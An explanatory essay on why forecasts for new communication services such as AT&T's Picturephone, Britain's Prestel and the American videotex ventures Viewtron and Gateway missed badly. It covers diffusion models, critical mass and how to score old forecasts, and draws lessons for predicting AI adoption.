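# What misjudged telecom adoption forecasts teach about predicting AI deployment

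## How new services spread, and what an adoption forecast has to get right

An adoption forecast is an estimate of how many people or organisations will use a product at a future date. In the 1960s AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone network, made such forecasts for a video telephone, and over the following decades governments and consulting firms made many more for other new communication services. Many were wrong by a factor of ten or more, mostly too high, though a few were far too low. Forecasts about artificial intelligence now guide very large investments, and they are difficult to make for a similar reason, since the product is new and its uses are still changing. The telecom forecasts are useful to study because their outcomes are known.

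### Deployment, adoption and use

Deployment means putting a product into service so that people can use it, whether or not anyone does. Adoption means that people or organisations start to use it. Intensity of use is how much they use it after that, measured, for example, in hours a week or calls a month. A company can deploy a service on schedule and get no adopters, and a service can have millions of adopters who rarely use it.

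In 2003, as Carey and Elton report in *When Media Are New*, a study of how people take up electronic media, 9 percent of American households owned a television that could display high-definition signals. Most of those households used the sets to watch DVDs. Cable and satellite companies did not yet carry many high-definition signals, and few buyers got the extra receiver and antenna needed to pick them up over the air. A forecast of 9 percent for that year would have been right about how many households owned the sets, but it would have overstated how many used them to watch high-definition broadcasts.

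An adoption figure means little unless readers know how adoption was measured. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study of web browsing on home computers, counts a household as an adopter of the chatbot ChatGPT if the household has ever used it. The researchers chose this measure so that they would not label a household a non-user of generative AI when it had only moved to a rival chatbot or to the phone app. That is reasonable for their question, but the measure can never go down, and it gives equal weight to a household that tried ChatGPT once in December 2022 and one that uses it every day.

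### The S-curve, take-off and critical mass

Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population over time. A graph of a successful product's total adopters by year usually looks like a stretched S, rising slowly, then steeply, then flattening as it nears a ceiling. Everett Rogers, the best-known scholar of the subject, explained the shape by differences among adopters. A few people who have money and tolerate risk go first, and most others wait to hear from them. The ceiling can be well below the whole population. Telephones reached 95 percent of American households at their peak, while cable television seems to have stopped at about two-thirds.

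Even a fad can produce an S-curve of cumulative adoption, because a running total cannot fall, so the shape alone doesn't show that a service will last. Citizens band radio, a two-way radio for cars and homes, went from about 200,000 American users in the early 1970s to 10 million in 1976, then fell to about 1 million by the early 1980s. A chart of everyone who had ever used one would have shown healthy growth followed by a plateau. The early part of the curve is also hard to interpret, because sales are low and flat both for products about to grow and for products that won't. Carey and Elton call it a "phantom S-curve" when promoters of a languishing product keep announcing that rapid growth is about to begin.

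Take-off is the point after which a new product's growth sustains itself and the product is unlikely to be withdrawn for lack of demand. In household durables it tends to be abrupt. Golder and Tellis (1997) found in *Will It Ever Fly?* that the sales curve had an elbow, where sales rose by more than 400 percent on average. Textbooks and diffusion models generally show smooth growth instead. Many of the managers they talked to did not know that most successful durables had a distinct take-off.

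Communication services face an extra hurdle, because each one is worth more to a user when other people have it. Rohlfs (1974), in *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service*, showed that such a service can typically settle at several different sizes at the same price. Suppose a thousand people could join a network that costs $10 a month, and each values it at 10 cents a month for every other member. With 50 members, each pays $10 for about $5 of value, so they leave and the network shrinks to nothing. With 200 members, each gets about $20 of value, so the rest of the thousand have good reason to join. The critical mass is the number of users above which a service is useful enough to attract more without special support, which in this example is about 100.

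The critical mass depends on the price. At $5 a month it falls to about 50 in the example, which is why a company may sell at a loss in the early years. Oren and Smith (1981), in *Critical Mass and Tariff Structure in Electronic Communications Markets*, built a fuller model that gives both the critical mass and the network's final size under different pricing schemes.

### The Bass model

The standard mathematical account of diffusion comes from the marketing scholar Frank Bass. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, assumed that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many people have already bought, and tested the idea on eleven household durables. Written for yearly figures, the model is:

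n(t) = [p + q × N(t−1) / M] × [M − N(t−1)]

Here n(t) is the number of people who adopt in year t, N(t−1) is the total who had adopted by the end of the year before, and M is the number who will ever adopt. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the chance that someone who has not yet adopted will do so this year regardless of what others do. The coefficient of imitation, q, sets how much the chance of adopting rises as the share who have already adopted grows. The first bracket is the chance that any one remaining person adopts this year, and the second is the number of people remaining.

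Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, illustrate the model with a room temperature control unit, for which p is 0.1, q is 0.41 and M is 16 million. The formula gives 1.6 million buyers in the first year, about 2.0 million in the second, 2.4 million in the third and a peak of about 2.5 million in the fourth. Sales then fall because fewer potential buyers are left.

M is hard to estimate early on. While adopters are still few, the second bracket is almost equal to M, and the formula shrinks to roughly n(t) = pM + q × N(t−1). We can then estimate q and the product pM from early sales, but learn almost nothing about M itself. Suppose two services each gain about 1,000 adopters in their first year and have a q of 0.5, but one will end with 100,000 users and the other with a million. After four years the formula puts their totals at about 7,850 and 8,100, a gap of 3 percent, which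 ordinary noise in sales data would hide. In the tenth year the smaller service peaks at 13,000 new adopters, while the larger one gains 34,000 and is still speeding up.

Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* that the difficulty of estimating M, the eventual number of users, comes from the data, so a better fitting method can't remove it. An estimate that uses only the adoption record and is right on average needs a number of adopters on the order of M to the power two-thirds. For a service with a million eventual users, that is about 10,000 people, or 1 percent. The forecaster has to wait until about two-thirds of the way to the peak of new adoption to see that many, because growth by imitation is close to exponential at first. Getting from one adopter to 10,000 takes four tenfold steps, and getting to the peak takes about as long as six.

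A Bass model fitted too early can produce large forecast errors. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted one to 33 quarters of data on home solar panels and used it to predict the next five. The predictions were off by 47 percent on average, against 16 percent for the best alternative, a model of individual households' choices. Adoption was still at an early stage and had not yet taken the S-shape that the Bass model fits. Bass himself acknowledged the general problem in a review that Carey and Elton quote, where he and two colleagues wrote that by the time there are enough observations "it is too late to use the estimates for forecasting purposes".

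One way round this is to estimate M from something other than the sales record. Baek and colleagues tested this on flu seasons, since epidemics follow nearly the same mathematics. Two-thirds of the way to the peak, about half of their predictions of its height were off by more than 50 percent. When they supplied the true size of the affected population, only a little over a tenth were off by that much. For a new product, Lilien and colleagues recommend a survey of long-term purchase intentions. But Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, had seen no evidence that surveys of potential users "have any value at all" for predicting demand. That may be too harsh for familiar goods, but people can misunderstand questions about unfamiliar ones. When early surveys asked about high-definition television, some people thought the question was whether they would like a new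 set with a good picture.

The other option is to borrow M, p and q from a similar earlier product. But nearly all products with a usable sales history were successes, and Lilien and colleagues warn that borrowing from them produces favourable forecasts for any product. The model makes this worse because it assumes that everyone counted in M eventually adopts, so it cannot easily represent a service that fails.

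### Putting failure into the forecast

Carey and Elton give failure a place by splitting the forecast in two. One part is the chance that the service takes off, and when. The other is the demand if it does. In symbols:

D(m) = the sum, for n from 1 to m, of p(n) × d(m|n)

D(m) is the expected demand in period m, p(n) is the probability that the service takes off in period n (unrelated to Bass's p), and d(m|n) is the demand in period m if take-off came in period n. The few sales before take-off count as zero.

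Carey and Elton give the example of a forecaster who thinks a product has a 0.8 chance of success and will sell 100 units in a given year if it succeeds, and none if it fails. A forecast of 100 ignores the possibility of failure. A forecast of 80 is right on average over many such products, but it is 20 units too low for each one that succeeds and 80 units too high for each one that fails. Carey and Elton think the difference hardly matters in practice because these forecasts are so rough. That is fair when the chance of success is 0.8, but when it is 0.1 the two possible forecasts are 10 and 100, a gap as large as many of the famous errors. The sensible approach is to publish the chance of success and the demand if the product succeeds as separate numbers.

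When a forecast covers several periods, the date of take-off starts to matter as much as its probability. Suppose a service will have 10,000 subscribers in the year it takes off, 40,000 a year later and 100,000 the year after that, and the forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible take-off dates as follows.

| Take-off | Chance | Subscribers in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
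| Year 1 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Year 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Year 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Later or never | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected demand | | 1,000 | 6,000 | 21,000 |

Expected demand in year 3 is 0.1 × 100,000 plus 0.2 × 40,000 plus 0.3 × 10,000, or 21,000. None of the four possible outcomes is close to that figure, and the most likely one is zero. A promoter who assumes that the service takes off at once will forecast 100,000, nearly five times the expected figure, even with a correct estimate of how many people want it. If every take-off date moves back by one year and nothing else changes, expected demand in year 3 drops from 21,000 to 6,000, so a short delay can look like a collapse in demand to anyone who checks the forecast that year.

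Elton observed that published forecasts usually show a single curve with no margin of error. He also noted that most new services should be expected to fail at first, yet most forecasts should be expected to predict success, because the people who commission them need to win over investors, regulators and early customers. Launching is often still rational. If a success would be worth ten times what a failure costs, a well-funded company can reasonably go ahead with little more than a one-in-ten chance, so a large firm's investment in a service is weak evidence that people will want it.

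### How to score an old forecast

Forecast errors are easiest to compare across cases as an error ratio, the forecast number divided by the actual number for the same date. A ratio of 10 means the forecast was ten times too high, and 0.1 means it was ten times too low. The direction of the error should be recorded as well as its size, because errors in opposite directions lead companies into opposite mistakes but can cancel out in a careless average. The ratio can't be calculated when the actual number is zero. In 1995, for example, a telecommunications consultancy predicted that 50 to 60 percent of American households would have "screen phones", telephones with a display for online information, by 2005, but the actual figure was zero.

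An error ratio also does not distinguish a service that never arrived from one that arrived late. That requires the adoption lag, the time between a product's first commercial launch and a stated level of use. DVD players took six years to reach half of American households, while the telephone, which went on sale in the late 1870s, took until 1946. With the lag, we can check whether a service ever reached the predicted level of use and, if so, how many years off the forecast was.

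A single score is little help with the next forecast until it is combined with others. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one at hand, and a base rate is how often, or by how much, something happened across that set. The choice of class can determine the forecast before any other work begins. A forecaster who compares a new communication service with successful household durables starts from a failure rate of zero, while one who compares it with all new consumer products starts from a rate above 90 percent, an estimate by Clayton Christensen and colleagues that Carey and Elton cite.

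Finally, a forecast has to predict how people will use the service. A forecaster may get the number of users about right and still be wrong about this, which matters a good deal to whoever has to build the service. Videotex is the standard example. From the late 1970s to the 1990s, it sent text and simple graphics from central computers over a telephone line to a home screen, often an adapted television set. The telephone monopolies that launched it in Europe had already paid for lines that stood idle most of the day, and each call to a computer would bring in money at little extra cost. They expected customers to buy pages of information and treated messages between users as an extra, but in most countries the messages did better.

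## AT&T's Picturephone and the later arrival of video calls

AT&T's Picturephone was a telephone with a camera and a small screen. AT&T began selling it to businesses in 1970 and gave up about three years later, after spending roughly $500 million. Its engineers built the system they had planned and launched it on schedule, but very few customers signed up. Video calls became common decades later, so AT&T was partly right that people would want them, but wrong about the product and the date.

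### From the World's Fair to Pittsburgh

Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, showed reporters a working two-way video telephone in 1930, but developing the technology for a commercial service took another three decades. In 1964 AT&T brought a new model to the World's Fair in New York, where visitors could talk to strangers at a matching exhibit in Disneyland. That June it opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington. A three-minute call cost $16 to $27, customers had to book a time, and the booths could call only each other. About 70 people tried them in the first six months, according to PhoneArena's *Did you know that Bell (now AT&T) had video telephone service*, and by 1968 AT&T had removed them.

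AT&T's Picturephone service for offices began on 1 July 1970 in the Golden Triangle, Pittsburgh's business district. BizTech's *AT&T Picturephone Helped Usher in the Video Conference Era* (2017), which draws on AT&T's company history, reports that the service started with 38 sets in eight companies. A set cost $160 a month, about $1,000 in 2016 dollars, including 30 minutes of calls. Each further minute cost 25 cents, and each extra set on the same line added $50 a month. The service expanded to Chicago in 1971. AT&T promised long-distance service but did not have it ready at launch.

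The price was high because each call needed so much equipment. An ordinary telephone line is one pair of copper wires. The Picturephone used three pairs, one for the voice and one for the picture in each direction, and the picture pairs needed an equalizer, a device that makes up for signal loss, about every mile. The local exchange needed a separate switch for the video. Beyond about six miles, further equipment turned the picture into a digital stream of 6.3 million bits per second. *The Picturephone System* (1971), a set of articles by Bell engineers, reports that two of these video signals took the place of 600 voice channels on a long-distance cable, so one video call used the capacity of 300 telephone calls. The customer got a black-and-white picture about five inches across, with half the lines of a television image, and only when the other person also had a set.

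T. V. Crater, who wrote the article on service standards, said the Picturephone's usefulness would initially "be limited by its cost" and later by its inadequacy compared with something newer. The designers therefore made the picture only as good as it needed to be to show a face.

A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets, fewer than it had started with. The national total peaked at about 500, mostly in Chicago, so AT&T had spent about a million dollars for each subscriber. Sources differ on when the service ended. Carey and Elton's *When Media Are New* dates the withdrawal to 1973, but AT&T's history records five subscribed sets in Pittsburgh in July 1974. *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, in Invention & Technology, reports that AT&T abandoned its efforts to market the Picturephone nationwide in 1973. This fits both dates, since a few customers kept their sets into the following year.

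### What AT&T forecast

The earliest Picturephone forecast with a firm date and a named author contains no sales figure. Julius Molnar, executive vice president of Bell Laboratories, made it in 1969 in his introduction to a special issue of the company's magazine, *The Picture of the Future*. He predicted that the Picturephone would displace existing means of communication "before the turn of the century", as the telephone had displaced letters and telegrams. He also expected it to make many trips unnecessary and reduce the need for dense cities. In the same issue, the engineer Irwin Dorros predicted that large corporations would adopt it first and homes would follow gradually.

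The well-known sales forecasts attributed to AT&T come from accounts written decades later, and they differ. Digital Trends, marking the fiftieth anniversary of the launch, reported a forecast of 50,000 sets in 25 cities by 1975. The Early Television Museum gives only a forecast of a million sets by 1980. None of the accounts cites an original AT&T document, so we cannot tell from them exactly what the company said in 1970.

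| Forecast | Where it appears | Outcome | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 sets by 1975 | Digital Trends | about 500 at the peak, fewer by 1975 | at least 100 |
| 100,000 sets by 1975 | AT&T's history, through BizTech; Invention & Technology | about 500 at the peak, fewer by 1975 | at least 200 |
| 1 million by 1980 | Invention & Technology; Digital Trends; Early Television Museum | service gone | none, since the actual number is zero |
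| 2 million by the mid-1980s | *When Media Are New* | service gone | none |
| 3 million by the mid-1980s | Invention & Technology | service gone | none |

The 100,000 figure is the best supported, because AT&T repeats it in its own history. The forecast of one million by 1980 is probably genuine, since three accounts attribute it to the company. The 50,000 figure may be an earlier or later version of the 1975 forecast, or it may cover only 25 cities. The evidence doesn't settle whether the forecast for the mid-1980s was two million or three million, but the difference hardly affects the lesson because AT&T had no Picturephone subscribers by then.

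After Picturephone's weak start in Pittsburgh, AT&T conceded that general use in homes would probably not come until the 1990s. This forecast was at least a decade later than its previous one, but still too early.

### What the trials measured

AT&T had done a good deal of research before the launch. At the World's Fair, its staff picked visitors at random, let them make a call and gave them a questionnaire about the service's usefulness and the set's design. Most of the nearly 700 people who answered rated the Picturephone highly, according to *Our love affair with the videophone*, and many said it added a personal touch to long-distance calls. Some accounts describe a cooler response, with complaints that the set was bulky and the picture small.

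AT&T next tested the Picturephone in offices. In 1965 Bell Laboratories put sets in 28 of its own offices, with instruments that recorded the length of every call and each use of the controls. The same year AT&T installed 35 stations at the chemical company Union Carbide in New York and Chicago. In 1969 it placed 41 improved sets in the Pittsburgh and New York offices of Westinghouse, the electrical manufacturer. While that trial was still running, Bell Labs reported that "acceptance by the users has been enthusiastic".

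These trials could find faults in the equipment but could not show whether people would subscribe. Visitors to the fair rated a novelty after talking to a stranger. In the office trials, AT&T equipped a group of colleagues all at once, so everyone had people to call from the first day, whereas a customer in 1970 had to pay $160 a month to reach a few dozen sets. The public booths were closer to a market test because callers paid, and about 70 people used them in six months. AT&T had that result more than five years before it launched the service in Pittsburgh. The booths were expensive and inconvenient, so the result did not prove that an office service would fail, but it was a reason to doubt the questionnaires.

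A. Michael Noll, who worked at Bell Laboratories and later in marketing at AT&T, wrote the standard account of the Picturephone's failure. In *Anatomy of a failure* (1992), which combines AT&T's market research with personal experience, he argued that most customers had no need to see the person they were calling, and that technology and cost had little to do with the failure. He found that the picture added little to an ordinary call and made it worse for some people. He also reported that people responded well to the invention but did not want to use it themselves, a distinction that a survey asking whether people like something will miss.

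Noll also criticised the company. NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* quotes his view that once top managers commit to a new product, its market research comes to represent only the positive findings. Noll also wrote that AT&T's original research had found a need for visual communication, particularly in business, but mostly for sending graphics, which the fax machine later did. The Picturephone was poor at this because its designers had optimised it for faces, and Carey and Elton note that it displayed text particularly badly.

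Molnar wrote in 1969 that most people who saw a Picturephone for the first time imagined using it to show objects or documents, or worried about how they would look on the other person's screen. Molnar attributed both reactions to novelty, because regular users came to value seeing the other person's face. But those regular users worked for Bell Laboratories and AT&T. The newcomers' reactions were better evidence of what customers would think, and they pointed to the two objections that Noll later described.

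Noll's own evidence on whether people mind being seen is thin. Noll used to ask lecture audiences whether they would like to see the person on the other end of a call, and some people raised their hands. Almost nobody did when asked whether they would like to be seen, and a number said they would pay extra not to have video. These answers have the same weakness as those to the World's Fair questionnaire, since nobody had to act on them.

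### Sound without pictures

Controlled experiments in the 1970s supported Noll's main point. Psychologists at the Communications Studies Group in London compared business communication in person, by two-way video and by sound alone. Carey and Elton conclude from the experiments that sound alone may work as well as the other two for many business purposes. Someone with the weaker case is more likely to win an argument over video than over an audio link. Pictures help more when feelings matter, when someone is giving a formal presentation, or when the callers do not share a first language.

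In two field trials, the Picturephone's success depended on the setting. Staff in a Chicago hospital system used it mainly as a hotline, and it was removed on the day the government funding ended. In Phoenix, Arizona, a Picturephone network linked the courts, the jail and the public defender's office, and the city was ready to pay to keep it. Defence lawyers there visited prisoners in person as often as before and talked to them more in total. But AT&T had by then decided that the Picturephone had no commercial future, and one city's criminal justice system was too small a market to change that decision.

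Meanwhile, audioconferencing, which lets three or more people in different places talk on one call, succeeded. AT&T showed little interest in it. The early push in the United States came from the University of Wisconsin-Extension, which in the late 1960s needed an affordable way to train nurses and teachers across the state. Small independent companies then built a business out of it, employing operators who connected each caller, fixed bad lines and reassured executives who were nervous about meeting people they couldn't see. By the mid-2000s the industry was earning somewhat over $2.5 billion a year worldwide. One industry watcher's educated guess was that North American office workers did 500 to 1,000 times as much audioconferencing as videoconferencing. Even if that guess was ten times too high, they did at least 50 times as much.

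Videoconferencing, which links groups in rooms with larger screens, had better equipment and the support of the big telephone companies. In the early 1970s, an hour between New York and San Francisco cost about $2,000. The cost of equipping a company's own room fell from nearly $1 million in the early 1980s to under $10,000 by the mid-1990s, yet use for ordinary business meetings stayed well below forecasts. AT&T's Picturephone Meeting Service did badly even at promotional rates, and Noll recalled in Fierce Network's *Is a video teleconferencing bubble emerging?* that AT&T's own employees made little use of it. Its rooms were often public, so people had to travel to one from their offices, and the local journey was part of what they disliked about business trips.

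Audioconferencing also had the advantage of working with every existing telephone, so a company could try it once, at almost no cost, with anyone who had a phone. The service started above its critical mass, while the Picturephone had to build a network from nothing.

### Video calls after the Picturephone

AT&T tried again in 1992 with the VideoPhone 2500, a colour set that cost $1,499 and worked over one ordinary telephone line, with no extra wiring or special monthly fee. The picture was poor. Ackerman, Chen and colleagues (1992) reported in *The Videophone*, an assessment published that April, that it showed at most ten frames a second, against about 30 for television, and only two at its sharpest setting. They expected its success to depend mainly on price and picture quality. A family that wanted to see distant grandparents needed two sets, for about $3,000. AT&T cut the price by $500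 in 1993 and had given up on the product by 1995.

*Prospects for video telephony* (1995), a reply to Noll published the same year, argued that he had overstated his case because better compression, lower costs and common standards were removing the technical barriers. It cited field trials in which people kept using video phones, and new uses such as staying aware of what colleagues in another place were doing. It also predicted that people at home would use video mostly for routine social calls. This was a better guide to later use than Bell Laboratories' expectation that the service would start with executives and spread to homes, since families keeping in touch were among the most promising early users. The reply was less useful on timing, because the barriers it described took another decade or more to fall.

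Mobile phones with video calling went on sale in Japan in 2001, along with third-generation (3G) mobile networks. By the mid-2000s few people used the feature. It drained the battery, and a caller had to hold the phone close enough for the microphone but far enough away for the camera.

Video calling did better on computers. Skype, a program for free calls over the internet, appeared in 2003 and added video on Windows computers a few years later. Laptop makers began to build in cameras, and Apple introduced FaceTime, its video calling service, in 2010. Yet in a book published that year, Carey and Elton wrote that videophones had not been widely adopted after about five decades. They also predicted that videoconferencing would not be in high demand for most business purposes, however cheap and well designed it became. They had reason to think so, because its use had jumped after the September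 2001 attacks and during the SARS outbreak but soon fell back each time.

The coronavirus pandemic of 2020 was a much longer disruption. The videoconferencing company Zoom counted about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 and more than 200 million in March 2020, though it counted a person once for each meeting attended. *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* (Young, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Chris Harrison, who attributed the surge to a sudden need across society at a time when most people had already come across the technology. Video calls thus took about 50 years to reach everyday use after the Pittsburgh launch. Counted from Skype's first video calls, the lag was about 15 years, which is not unusual for a communication product.

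### Price, critical mass or no wish to be seen

Price kept customers away in 1970, but it does not fully explain the Picturephone's failure. The VideoPhone also failed, though it cost much less over a year than a Picturephone subscription. 3G phones could make video calls, but people mostly ignored the feature.

Some people were also reluctant to be seen. Bunk's *A Prehistory of Zoom* summarises the communications scholar Hannah Spaulding, who attributes part of the Picturephone's failure to worries about privacy and to pressure on women about how they and their homes looked. Such reluctance makes a video call less valuable, but many people will put up with being seen when they care enough about the call. Before video calling was free, Ecuadorian immigrants in New York paid $1.50 a minute at a storefront to see their families. In 2020 office workers accepted being on screen because they could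 not meet in person.

Critical mass fits the record best when combined with Noll's point that a picture adds little to most calls. With 33 sets in Pittsburgh, each subscriber could reach 32 others, so the $160 monthly bill was worth paying only if being able to see each of them was worth an average of about $5 a month more than telephone service alone. Most subscribers would have had no reason to call most of the others. A lower price reduced that barrier, but a buyer still had to find someone else willing to buy a set for a small improvement.

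Laptops and smartphones removed the barrier because people bought them for other reasons. Once both callers owned a camera and the software was free, even a small benefit made a video call worthwhile. Cameras alone had not been enough on 3G phones, because video calls were awkward to make and only some handsets supported them. The pandemic then made seeing the other person more valuable, because many meetings could no longer happen in person.

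A forecaster in 1970 could have asked two questions that AT&T's sales figures did not separate. The first was how many people would pay for a device whose only new feature was the picture, and the public booths had already suggested that few would. The second was when people would own a screen and a camera for some other purpose. Nobody could have answered the second question accurately in 1970, but asking it would have been a reason not to promise a million sets by 1980.

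## Videotex in Britain and the United States: Prestel, Viewtron and Gateway

The British Post Office ran the country's telephones in the 1970s and, like AT&T, hoped that a video telephone would bring in new traffic. Carey and Elton report in *When Media Are New* that the Picturephone's failure in America ended that hope. The Post Office turned instead to a system, designed by its engineer Sam Fedida, that let people call up pages of text from a central computer. It opened this service to the public as Prestel in September 1979. Prestel's director hoped for a million sets by 1984, but in July of that year it had 47,000 terminals, mostly in businesses. American newspaper companies copied the idea and gave up within three years of launching.

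### Prestel in the home

To use Prestel in 1981, a household needed a telephone line and a television adapted to show Prestel pages. The user dialled the Prestel computer, connected the line to the television and saw a welcome page. They then pressed numbers on a keypad to move through increasingly specific menus to the page they wanted, or went straight to it if they knew its number. Each page held 24 lines of 40 characters, with its price on the top line. Publishers, airlines, government departments and other "information providers" wrote the pages, rented space for them on British Telecom's computer and set their own charges, from nothing to 50p a page. While one person used Prestel, nobody else in the house could make a call or watch that television.

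*The Viability of Viewdata as a Mass Medium* (Davenport, 2023) gives the 1981 prices. The table applies them to a household that already had a television and a telephone, used Prestel for 50 minutes a week in the evenings and looked at five pages a week at 5p each.

| Item | Price | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptor for the television | £200 | £200 |
| Socket on the existing telephone line | £15 | £15 |
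| Subscription | £6.50 a quarter | £26 |
| Computer time | 4p for four minutes | £26 |
| Pages | 5p each | £13 |
| Total | | £280 |

Telephone calls cost extra. Renting an adapted set instead of buying the adaptor cost £18 to £30 a month, raising the total to £296 to £440. Roughly half of homes had no telephone and would also have had to pay £80 for a new line. About three-quarters of the £280 went on equipment, so a family had to spend most of the money before it could find out whether Prestel was useful.

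### Forecasts and subscriber counts

Forecasters expected Prestel to grow faster and faster, but it added only a few thousand users a year at first.

| Forecast | Outcome | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 sets by 1979 | 7,000 | 7 |
| 100,000 customers by 1980 | about 10,000 | 10 |
| 500,000 terminals by 1983 | about 35,000 subscribers in mid-1983 | 14 |
| 1 million sets by 1984 | 24,000 or 47,000, depending on the source | 42 or 21 |
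| 2 million terminals by 1985 | about 80,000 at most | at least 25 |

The forecasts for 1983 and 1985 come from *Videotex in Europe* (1985), an industry survey by the consultancy Butler Cox, and the others from Davenport. The last outcome is an upper limit that assumes Prestel kept adding 2,000 users a month, its best rate in 1984, until the end of 1985. The million was a hope of Prestel's director, Alex Reid, but the government had a similar goal of 800,000 terminals within five years.

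Prestel's first missed forecast is weak evidence about demand. Manufacturers had promised 50,000 adapted sets for 1979 but had made only about 6,000 by the end of that year, so Prestel could not have reached the forecast however many people wanted it. By 1983 manufacturers were selling several kinds of terminal, so a shortage doesn't explain the later missed forecasts.

The two counts for 1984 probably describe different dates. Davenport's figure of 24,000 sets sold, 20,000 of them to businesses, comes from a magazine published in 1983. It fits British Telecom's own figure of 18,000 for 1982 and growth of about 500 a month. A text in the World of Spectrum archive gives 35,000 subscribers for mid-1983, which may be higher because some subscribers used a home computer and never bought a set. Butler Cox counted 47,000 terminals on the public service in July 1984, 60 percent of them in businesses,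 and left out another 10,000 to 15,000 on companies' private systems. Davenport also mentions a peak of about 150,000 subscribers, which may include users abroad but is still less than a sixth of Reid's million.

### The market trial

British Telecom commissioned a study in which Research Surveys of Great Britain followed 1,550 volunteers who had agreed to take a free adapted set for six months. Interviewers questioned them before the set arrived, then two months and six months after. Separately, researchers examined customers' bills and recorded every tenth call to the Prestel computers, 10,000 calls in all.

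Davenport dates the interviews from October 1978 to June 1979, but also writes that the trial began only two months before the launch on 11 September 1979. If the trial began then, its six months would have ended four months after the launch. If the interview dates are right, the interviews finished before the launch but the analysis did not, since the researchers produced their reports during 1980 and the first half of 1981. By then manufacturers had designed their sets, information providers had filled thousands of pages and British Telecom had advertised the service to the public.

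British Telecom had also brought the launch forward from 1980. Davenport lists five reasons. The government had promised £100 million, eight manufacturers had promised sets, and information providers had already rented 100,000 pages, though British Telecom had expected only 30,000. People at demonstrations had responded well, and an early start would help exports. Of these reasons, only the demonstrations involved possible customers, who had paid nothing. Once the suppliers had committed themselves, another delay might have made them lose confidence, so there was pressure to launch whatever the trial found.

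In the trial, 78 percent of households, but only 21 percent of businesses, thought Prestel an expensive luxury. After two months, about a quarter of the households thought they might keep it and almost half said they would not. Among businesses, 52 percent planned to keep it and 13 percent did not. Households were unwilling to pay more than £13 a month in rent, well below the cheapest set on the 1981 price list. Residential users made only 6 percent of the recorded calls, and mostly looked up business information.

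In early 1980, according to Butler Cox, British Telecom suspended its efforts to sell Prestel to homes until it had something distinctive to offer them, and concentrated on particular trades. Travel agents adopted Prestel because tour operators and airlines put their information on it. This strategy had modest success, and British Telecom kept the service until 1994.

The home services that followed had mixed results. Micronet, which sent software to home computers, had more than 10,000 users by 1984. If nearly all were at home, they accounted for over half of Prestel's roughly 19,000 domestic terminals. Homelink, a home banking service, gave customers free or subsidised terminals. Its backers forecast 100,000 subscribers by the end of 1986, but by mid-1984 it had about 3,000. Cheap equipment was therefore not enough on its own, although the French government's approach included giving away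 millions of Minitel terminals. Prestel also competed with teletext, a free service that sent pages of news, weather and sports results with the ordinary television signal. About two million British homes had teletext sets by the end of 1984.

### The American forecasts

More than a dozen countries tried Prestel's technology, among them West Germany, which later chose a different display standard for its own service, Bildschirmtext. In the United States, newspaper companies took the lead. According to a later article in the magazine AJR, *Business Week* reported in June 1981 that hundreds of companies were confident videotex would be "big business" by 1990.

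Carey (1991), in *The Market for New Residential Services*, found that forecasts of the number of American households using videotex in 1990 had ranged from 4 million to 25 million. *When Media Are New*, a later book by Carey and Elton, lists six forecasts from the early and mid-1980s with a median of about 9 million. Both works put the actual number at about one million. The book gives errors of between 7 and 20 or more times, so its lowest forecast was about 7 million and its list must omit the forecast of 4 million. Across both accounts, every forecast was too high, by a factor of between 4 and 25 and typically about 9.

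Even the one million is a generous count. Promoters at first used the word videotex for services with colour graphics and simple menus, and did not want it applied to plain-text services such as CompuServe, which computer hobbyists used. When the graphical services did badly, their promoters accepted a wider definition that made the market look bigger. CompuServe had nearly 600,000 subscribers by 1990, so the forecasts were further off under the original definition.

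Meeting the forecasts would also have required far more equipment than people owned. In 1990 about 23 million American households had a personal computer, but only 15 percent of those computers had a modem, the device that connects a computer to a telephone line. Even if every household with a modem had subscribed, there would have been about 3.5 million subscribers, fewer than the lowest forecast. In the mid-1980s, Baer had written in *Information Technologies in the Home* that he expected more than half of the home computers sold in 1988 to be able to communicate.

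A forecast with a longer horizon did better. In 1982 the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, predicted that videotex and teletext would be fairly widespread by 1998, though not in every home. Both technologies had disappeared from American homes by then, but the Pew Research Center notes that about a quarter of Americans were online, using the internet for much of what the institute had described.

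### Viewtron and Gateway

Knight-Ridder, a newspaper publisher, sent a small team to England to study Prestel and build an American version. One member recalled in Digital Riptide's *An oral history of the epic collision between journalism and digital technology* that an executive called the effort the company's Manhattan Project, and that the team kept quiet for fear that Times Mirror, another newspaper company, would get ahead. Many publishers also feared that telephone companies would enter electronic publishing and take their business. These fears help explain why publishers invested so much with so little evidence of demand.

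Viewtron opened in southern Florida in October 1983, with technology from AT&T. It offered news, banking, travel booking, games, electronic mail and discussion forums. Subscribers needed a special terminal. AT&T had priced it at $900 but soon cut the price to $600, less than it cost to make. People were reluctant to buy or rent a machine that did only one thing, so Viewtron's staff wrote software that let personal computers connect, and the company lowered its prices and introduced a flat rate.

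Subscriptions then rose from about 3,000 to more than 20,000 in six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight-Ridder is closing its videotext service* (1986). The service was still losing money, and Knight-Ridder closed it on 31 March 1986. According to Poynter (2003), Knight-Ridder put six years of research and more than $50 million into Viewtron, or about $2,500 for each final subscriber. Six months of growth, helped by lower prices, are not enough to show whether Viewtron was close to take-off.

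Times Mirror started Gateway in southern California in 1984, also with AT&T. Its customers could bank, shop, book travel and order tickets from home. It closed in the same month as Viewtron. The Los Angeles Times' *Times Mirror to End Its Gateway Videotex Service* gives one reason why switching to personal computers would not have saved it. About 12 million American homes had a computer, but only about a million owners had a modem, and at most 6 percent of those lived in Times Mirror's market. Gateway could therefore have reached no more than 60,000 homes that way. AJR estimates that American companies had lost at least $100 million on videotex by the mid-1980s.

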